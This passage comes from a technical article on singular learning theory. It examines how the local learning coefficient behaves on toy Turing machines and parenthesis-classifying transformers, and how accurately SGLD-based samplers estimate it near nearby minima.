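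Their worked example, *detectA*, has to accept a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" at the left end of the string. It moves right past each B and, when it finds an A, switches to "accept" and stays there. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the table has six rows. Each row allows two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves, so there are 30 parameters.

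Murfet and Troiani run this machine for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change the output on their own. Three of the other six change the output only for the string BA, so their effects on the output are proportional, and the Hessian has rank 4. In a regular model it would have rank 30.

They also look at a second machine for the same task, which erases what it reads and moves left after finding an A. They vary one entry in each machine, keeping all the others fixed, and find λ = 1/2 for both. They don't compute the full λ of either machine, so their claim that machines with equal outputs can have different λ rests on the general argument.

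### Three machines for one function

We can compute full values of the coefficient with a simpler kind of noise, in which the machine itself misreads its table, independently each time it uses an entry. Error probabilities cannot be negative, so the effects of different misreadings cannot cancel. Near a correct machine, the chance of a wrong output is therefore equivalent to a sum of products, one for each combination of misreadings that makes an output wrong. The loss behaves like the square of this sum.

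Each misreading that makes an output wrong by itself contributes 1/2 to λ. The machine that stays put has the same six of these as before, which contribute 3 in total. The remaining errors involve two misreadings. After finding an A, the machine may write the wrong symbol or move by mistake, which can leave it in the state "accept" over a blank or a B. The output is then wrong only if the machine also misreads the next state there. In the largest low-loss region, these two state errors (one for blanks, one for B's) have small probabilities, while the probabilities of the writing and moving errors are unconstrained. The two state errors together add 1 to λ, so λ = 4 and m = 1.

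We now change one instruction so that the machine switches to "reject" if it reads a blank in the state "accept". This never happens without an error, so the new machine runs exactly like the old one on every string. But each of three more misreadings can now give the wrong result on the string A on its own: writing a blank over the A, moving left, or moving right. Nine single misreadings contribute 9/2. The one remaining pair, writing a B over the A and then misreading the next state, adds 1/2 and raises m to 2.

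| Machine | Misreadings that spoil an output alone | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put after finding an A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Erases symbols and moves left after finding an A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stays put, unused instruction changed to "reject" | 9 | 5 | 2 |

**All three machines compute the same function, but λ is 4 for the first two and 5 for the third.** The ratio of posterior mass near the first machine to that near the third grows like n/log n. The first two machines work differently from each other even though they have the same λ, while the first and third take the same steps unless an error occurs.

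Program length does not explain these values. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) showed that if a program uses m of M available states and n of N available symbols, λ is at most ½(M + N)mn. For a machine that uses both of its two states and all three of its symbols, this bound is 15, half the number of parameters. They note that λ also depends on how a program uses its states and symbols.

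### Steering training between two solutions

If λ influences which solution training finds, changing the data so that one solution's λ rises should make that solution rarer. Wang and Murfet tested this on small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. The correct answer is "true" if the parentheses nest properly, as in (()), and "false" otherwise. The training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but do not nest. Two rules therefore fit all the training data:

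- *Nested* accepts only properly nested strings.
- *Equal-Count* accepts any string with equal numbers of each parenthesis.

The two rules disagree on some strings, so they are different functions. They can share a zero-loss set only because the training data omit those strings. Accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network follows, since it is near 1 for Nested and near 0 for Equal-Count.

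Wang and Murfet started from 30 networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had trained in 2025. For 1,024 training strings, they estimated how much extra weight on each string would raise λ at each network. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count and picked out two kinds of string with large differences:

- "Almost nested" strings nest properly except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Extra weight on them should raise λ mainly at Nested networks.
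- "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least half of the string. Extra weight on them should raise λ mainly at Equal-Count networks.

Both rules classify all these strings as false. For each kind, the researchers built a new training set by replacing some of the original false examples with newly generated strings. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

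| Training data | Estimated λ compared with the original data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher at Nested, nearly unchanged at Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower at both, with a larger drop at Nested | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings moved training towards Nested, as intended. They were supposed to do this by raising λ at Equal-Count, but they lowered λ at Nested instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

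The results show that estimates of λ can help choose data that steer training, but they are weaker evidence that λ itself caused this effect. At a parameter with exactly zero loss, reweighting the same set of strings changes K only by bounded factors, so the true λ cannot change. Both kinds of string already occur in the original data, at roughly 0.5% and 3.7% of random samples. The measured changes must therefore come from the trained networks' small remaining loss, or from constants in the volume law that still matter at the sampler's scale. The experiment also had no control dataset that was changed by the same amount without affecting the gap in λ. As Wang and Murfet say, it is still a hypothesis that gradient training finds the solutions that the posterior favours.

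### What can a change in λ between checkpoints mean?

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often track λ during training and look for new structure where it changes. But λ can change because the network has learned a new algorithm, or because its weights have moved within one zero-loss set. Four checks help to tell these apart, provided the change is larger than the sampling error:

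1. **Compare the losses.** If the population loss has changed, so has the function.
2. **Compare the outputs, including on kinds of input that the training data lack.** In the parentheses task, only the omitted strings separate the two rules.
3. **If the outputs agree, look for redundancy.** Find units with zero weights and units that duplicate each other, and compute the ranks of linear layers and their products.
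4. **Delete the dead units, merge the copies and compare what is left.** If the reduced networks match up to symmetries such as swaps and rescalings, only the redundancy has changed. If they don't match, the same function may have two different implementations, and the next step is to compare the networks' internal activations.

Two networks can have equal training loss without computing the same function. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Since their test accuracy differed, these runs had learned different functions.

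The fourth check has a known answer for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Sussmann also proved that two such networks without superfluous units compute the same function only if they differ by swaps and sign flips. Any two exact solutions therefore reduce to the same small network, and a difference in λ between them can come only from how the spare units are redundant. Deeper networks can compute the same function in different ways.

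An unchanged λ doesn't rule out a new algorithm, since two of the *detectA* machines work differently and both have λ = 4. Comparisons of λ are safest within one architecture and one dataset. Lau and colleagues likewise recommend comparing relative values between models that share a context, for example by varying one training setting at a time.

### Does λ measure the complexity of an implementation?

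Murfet and Troiani argue that the local learning coefficient reflects the structure of the implementation. In a network or a noisy Turing machine, a slight change to one parameter alters one small part of the computation. Some of these changes never affect the output, and changes elsewhere can compensate for others. This freedom to vary the parameters depends on how the parts work together, not just on the function they compute. Murfet and Troiani call the resulting view *structural Bayesianism*, in which the posterior can assign more probability to one implementation than another even when both make identical predictions.

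Their bound for error-correcting machines supports this. If a machine gives the right output despite any C misreadings from a chosen set of d, and all other errors are excluded, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). The 24 harmless misreadings of *detectA* meet this condition with C = 1, so the bound is 6 instead of 12.

The best argument against this reading is that λ depends on the system that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part, so nothing inside it can affect λ. They accept this dependence because they think a program's internal structure belongs to its execution as well as its table. But Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task, changes by at most a constant when one switches universal machines, and no comparable theorem exists for λ. λ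 also depends on there being a small chance of error in the labels. Without it, K would be proportional to the probability of a wrong output instead of the square of that probability, and every λ in the table of machines would double.

The change to the *detectA* instruction increases λ from 4 to 5 without altering any error-free run, so λ partly measures what would happen after an error. A program with a backup for a fragile step can have a lower λ than one without, although most people would say the backup makes the program more complicated.

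It is therefore safer to read λ as a measure of how precisely an implementation's parameters must be set. Two solutions can be meaningfully compared on this measure within one network and one dataset. Finding out whether the solution with the lower λ also uses fewer parts or a simpler algorithm requires looking inside the network.

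## Can sampling tell nearby minima apart?

For most trained networks, nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how much higher the loss is on average. These estimates can distinguish two nearby minima only if the samples around each minimum stay close to it.

### The estimator

Let w₀ be a minimum and n the number of observations. Lau and colleagues sample parameters w from the density proportional to

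exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w₀‖²)

and define the estimate as

**λ̂(w₀) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀)),**

where E is the average over the sampled parameters. They set β = 1/log n, which gives the data less weight than in the ordinary posterior (β = 1), so the samples spread further. The number γ sets the strength of a Gaussian pull toward w₀. With n = 10⁶, nβ is about 72,000.

To see why this gives λ, ignore the pull and the randomness of the data, and write t for nβ. The total weight near w₀ is Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK) dw, which by the earlier formula for posterior mass is roughly a constant times t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). The average of K under these weights is minus the derivative of log Z, so

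t E[K] ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t.

Randomness in the data also shifts the estimate. For a normal model with unknown mean and true mean 0, λ is 1/2, but at n = 10⁶ the expected estimate at w₀ = 0 is 0.46, because the best fit to the data lies slightly away from 0. The estimate is 1/2 if w₀ is instead the best-fitting parameter.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with SGLD. Each step changes w by −(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w₀)] plus Gaussian noise of variance ε, where ε is the step size and the gradient comes from a small batch of data. The chain starts at w₀, and they exclude an initial burn-in period from the average.

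### The neighbourhood condition

Hitchcock and Hoogland state the definition for a bounded neighbourhood of w₀ in which no point has a lower loss than w₀ and no point with the same loss has a smaller λ. It then follows from a theorem of Watanabe's that λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased, under some further technical assumptions.

The loss K = a²‖b‖², where b has two coordinates, shows what goes wrong without the second condition. Its zero-loss set is the plane a = 0, where λ = 1/2, and the line b = 0, where λ = 1 except at the origin. The true λ at the point (δ, 0) on the line is 1 for any δ ≠ 0. But if a chain reaches the plane, its average is closer to 1/2 because there is much more low-loss volume there.

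We can compute the expected estimate exactly, because for any fixed a the samples of b are Gaussian. With n = 10⁶ and no noise in the data, it is:

| γ | Estimate at (1, 0) | Estimate at (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At (1, 0), a pull of γ = 100 or 1000 keeps the samples away from the plane, and the estimate is nearly correct. With γ = 1, a common choice in practice, the estimate is half the correct value.

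At (0.1, 0) no value of γ works, and the estimate never rises above about 0.54. To keep a away from zero, γ has to be well above 1/δ², or 100. But the loss has a curvature of only 2δ² in the b directions, which affects the samples only if γ is well below 2nβδ², or about 1,450. These bounds are too close together for γ to satisfy both conditions. In general their ratio, 2nβδ⁴, has to be large, which matches the earlier limit on the volume law near a crossing.

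Watanabe's theorem also doesn't cover the estimator with the Gaussian pull, because the pull gives some weight to every parameter, however distant. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this version still has the right coefficient under conditions on γ that they leave open. In the example, no fixed γ can satisfy such conditions at points like (δ, 0), because the plane dominates once n is large enough. At (1, 0) with γ = 100, that would take about 10⁴⁵ observations, so the limit has little bearing on practice, but a proof would need γ to grow with n.

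### Multiplicity lowers the estimate

Even when w₀ is the most degenerate point in its neighbourhood, the estimate is too low if m is above 1. For the product loss (w₁w₂)² on [−1, 1]², the total weight is √(π/t) (log t + 1.96), as in the posterior calculation. Hence

t E[K] = 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96).

With n = 10⁶ observations, the expected estimate at the origin is 0.42, although λ is 0.50. A longer chain would not correct this error, because 0.42 is the exact average. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 4 × 10⁴⁴ observations.

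We can compare the origin with the axis point (1, 0) by using a Gaussian pull instead of the square. At (1, 0), λ is also 1/2, but m = 1.

| γ | Estimate at the origin | Estimate at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

With γ = 1 the two points look the same, because both sets of samples cover the crossing and much of the axes. With γ = 100 they look very different, and someone who read the estimates as values of λ would wrongly conclude that λ drops at the origin, when only m changes there. Part of the gap arises because the pull toward the origin keeps both weights so small that the loss hardly restricts them.

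Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tests a different estimator on the same product loss and notes the same downward shift. This estimator, which Imai proposed in 2019, is (nβ)² times the variance of Lₙ over the samples. It does not use Lₙ(w₀), so there is no need to choose a value to subtract when a mid-training checkpoint is not a minimum. Multiplicity still affects it, however. With Cai's settings (nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1/4), its exact value for the product loss is again about 0.42.

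Such checkpoints aren't safe to interpret with the variance estimator either. Cai shows that on a loss with a constant slope and no curvature, the usual estimate is negative and the variance estimate is positive, with equal magnitudes that depend on γ. Noise from small batches also inflates the variance. In small image classifiers halfway through training, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance, so Cai measures it by evaluating the same parameters on several batches and then subtracts it.

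### What the settings decide

For a quadratic loss, the combined effect of γ and β has a simple formula. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that a direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. A direction counts in full only if nβμ is much larger than γ. With n = 10⁶ and γ = 1, a direction of curvature 1/72,000 contributes 1/4, the same as a direction in which the loss grows like a fourth power. One estimate at one setting cannot tell a very shallow quadratic direction from a truly degenerate one.

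In practice nβ is often far below its theoretical value of n/log n. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes a typical tuning procedure. The researchers first looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed level, then raised nβ as close to n/log n as they could. They settled on nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. At nβ = 30, the exact value for the product loss on the square would be 0.31.

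If the step size is too small, the chain spreads out too slowly and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until its loss stops rising, and they warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is far too low. They also report negative estimates when the chain moves to parameters with a lower loss than w₀. A stronger pull toward w₀ prevents this but can outweigh the loss's influence on the chain.

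Step size and chain length can affect how far the samples spread more than γ does. In a flat direction, the noise spreads a chain by about √(εT) after T steps. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of about 3,000 steps, which gives a spread of about 0.02 per weight. With γ = 1, the pull would limit the spread to 1, but the pull would take around ten million steps to have much effect. The neighbourhood such a chain explores therefore depends on when it stops.

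Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings for one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate at several step sizes. They advise keeping these settings fixed when comparing estimates. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the last table shows that the same γ = 100 gives very different errors at the two points.

Large networks may have no suitable γ. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Under the usual pull, the samples moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull. The team instead sampled one attention head or layer component at a time, inside an explicit region where the predictions barely change. They also computed the purely quadratic estimate on the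 same samples, to see how much of the result came from anything beyond curvature.

### Tests against known values

Researchers mostly test sampling on deep linear networks. In the first large tests, Furman and Lau sampled at randomly generated minima of networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's formula. But this formula gives the global coefficient, and a random minimum can have a larger λ. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

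The local coefficient at a minimum can differ from the global coefficient by several percent. For example, if one of two 100 × 100 layers has rank 50 and the other is invertible, their product has rank 50 and λ at this minimum is 5000, while the global coefficient for the same target is 4687.5. An estimator that returned the global value here would be about 6% too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by computing λ at the sampled point itself. They used two kinds of minimum:

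- *Special* points have the lowest possible rank pattern and therefore the smallest λ.
- *Generic* points have layers of random rank and are usually less degenerate.

In both cases they started with layers of zeros and ones, then applied random changes of basis, which make the weights look more realistic without changing λ or m.

They compared SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size, smaller where recent gradients were large. AdamSGLD does the same and averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC adds momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Every test used n = 10⁶, β = 1/log n, γ = 1, batches of 500 and a single chain of 50,000 steps, keeping only the last 10%. They drew 100 random problems for each class of network.

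They directly compared special and generic points only in the small networks where they could compute λ at both, and they tuned the step size separately for each kind of point.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | At most slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate on average | Accurate, with less scatter |

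All five samplers gave more scattered estimates at special points. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. Multiplicity explains at most a small part of SGLD's underestimates. These networks have at most five layers, so m is at most 7 and (m − 1)/log(nβ) is at most about 0.5, whereas λ is in the tens or hundreds for most of the networks.

SGLD's estimates are too low where λ is smallest, and the RMSProp and Adam variants' estimates are too high where λ is larger. These errors would also exaggerate the difference in λ between strata, such as between a special and a generic point of the same network.

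In the larger networks, where only special points were available, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best. SGLD could reach an average error of zero, but only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. In practice, failures are easier to detect with RMSPropSGLD than with AdamSGLD. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum, half the number of parameters. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no clear sign that the step size is too large.

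Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured *order preservation*, the share of pairs in which the point with the larger true λ gets the larger estimate. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes. Most applications need this property because they track changes in λ rather than its absolute value. But each problem has its own random depth, width and target rank, so every pair compares two different networks. Their coefficients can differ by a large factor, which makes them easy to order. A good score therefore doesn't show that a sampler can order two minima of one network.

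One earlier test compared minima of a single network. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which changes neither the function nor λ, and the estimates stayed constant. However, they had to set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which largely cancels the rescaling's effect. And because λ is the same at all these points, the test could show only that the estimator does not produce false differences.

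### Exact values with two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared SGLD with the results of their exact algorithm on the two-parameter polynomial networks described earlier, which repeat one layer L times. They used γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps. With a squaring activation, the results at the origin were:

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
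| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD's estimates were also too low in every finished run with higher-power activations, and the method broke down numerically in the largest cases. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used one fixed set of hyperparameters, so better tuning might reduce the errors.

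Short chains probably explain much of the pattern. With these settings, a chain spreads by about 0.3 in each weight. The five-layer loss behaves like the one-layer loss to the power 31, so it is still practically zero at that distance from the origin. The chain would have to move much further out before the loss was large enough to constrain it, and until then the average loss is too low.

The estimates in this table are in the right order, but the full results contain a reversal. For two layers, λ is 0.1875 with a cubic activation and 0.15 with a fourth-power activation, while the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093. Fixed settings therefore don't guarantee the right order, even with only two parameters. These comparisons, too, are between different losses, because the results cover only the origin for each loss.

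### What separating two strata would take

None of these tests checks whether the estimates at two minima of the same network differ by as much as their known coefficients do. Such a test would be possible with linear networks. One could fix the widths and target, generate minima with different rank patterns, and sample around each with the same settings and data.

The difficulty would depend heavily on which strata are compared. For two 100 × 100 layers and a zero target, λ ranges from 3750 to 5000, but the two lowest values differ by only 0.5. By the variance formula that Cai uses, (nβ)² times the variance of Lₙ is about λ, so one independent sample of nβLₙ has a standard deviation of √λ, or about 61 here. A few samples around each minimum would therefore be enough to detect the largest difference, 1,250. Detecting a difference of 0.5 at two standard errors would take about 120,000 independent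 samples around each minimum, and successive steps of a chain are far from independent. Any bias in the estimates would also have to be the same at both minima to within a fraction of 0.5.

More samples do not help if the strata are too close together. In the example K = a²‖b‖² with δ = 0.1, raising n to about 44 million and γ to 2,500 would bring the expected estimate to 0.93, close to the true value of 1. In a linear network, the smallest nonzero singular value of a layer corresponds to δ, because it is the distance to the nearest matrix of lower rank. Hitchcock and Hoogland's changes of basis keep these singular values above about 0.37. In trained networks they can be smaller, so the strata may be harder to separate than those in the benchmark.

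Differences in m are even harder to detect. The error due to multiplicity shrinks as nβ grows, so one could look for these differences by repeating the estimate at several values of nβ. But for the product loss on the square, raising nβ from 10⁴ to 10⁵ changes the estimate only from 0.41 to 0.43.

There is also no proof that the chains sample the intended distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the usual convergence theorems for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. A deep linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N, which satisfies this assumption only if N = 1. They also cite a theorem that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

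The loss K = w⁴ shows why. Without the noise and the pull, one step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². If w² is above 1/(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands further from it than it started, and the next overshoot is larger. With n = 10⁶ and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, this happens beyond |w| ≈ 8. A chain started at zero is very unlikely to get that far in a few thousand steps, but with unlimited time the noise would carry it there.

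Convergence theorems for bounded regions would avoid this problem but would not cover the experiments, where only the pull and the length of the run confine the chain. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard it as a central open question what determines the region a chain effectively samples. Until someone answers it, we have no general way to check whether the samples around a minimum have stayed within its own stratum or reached a more degenerate one nearby.
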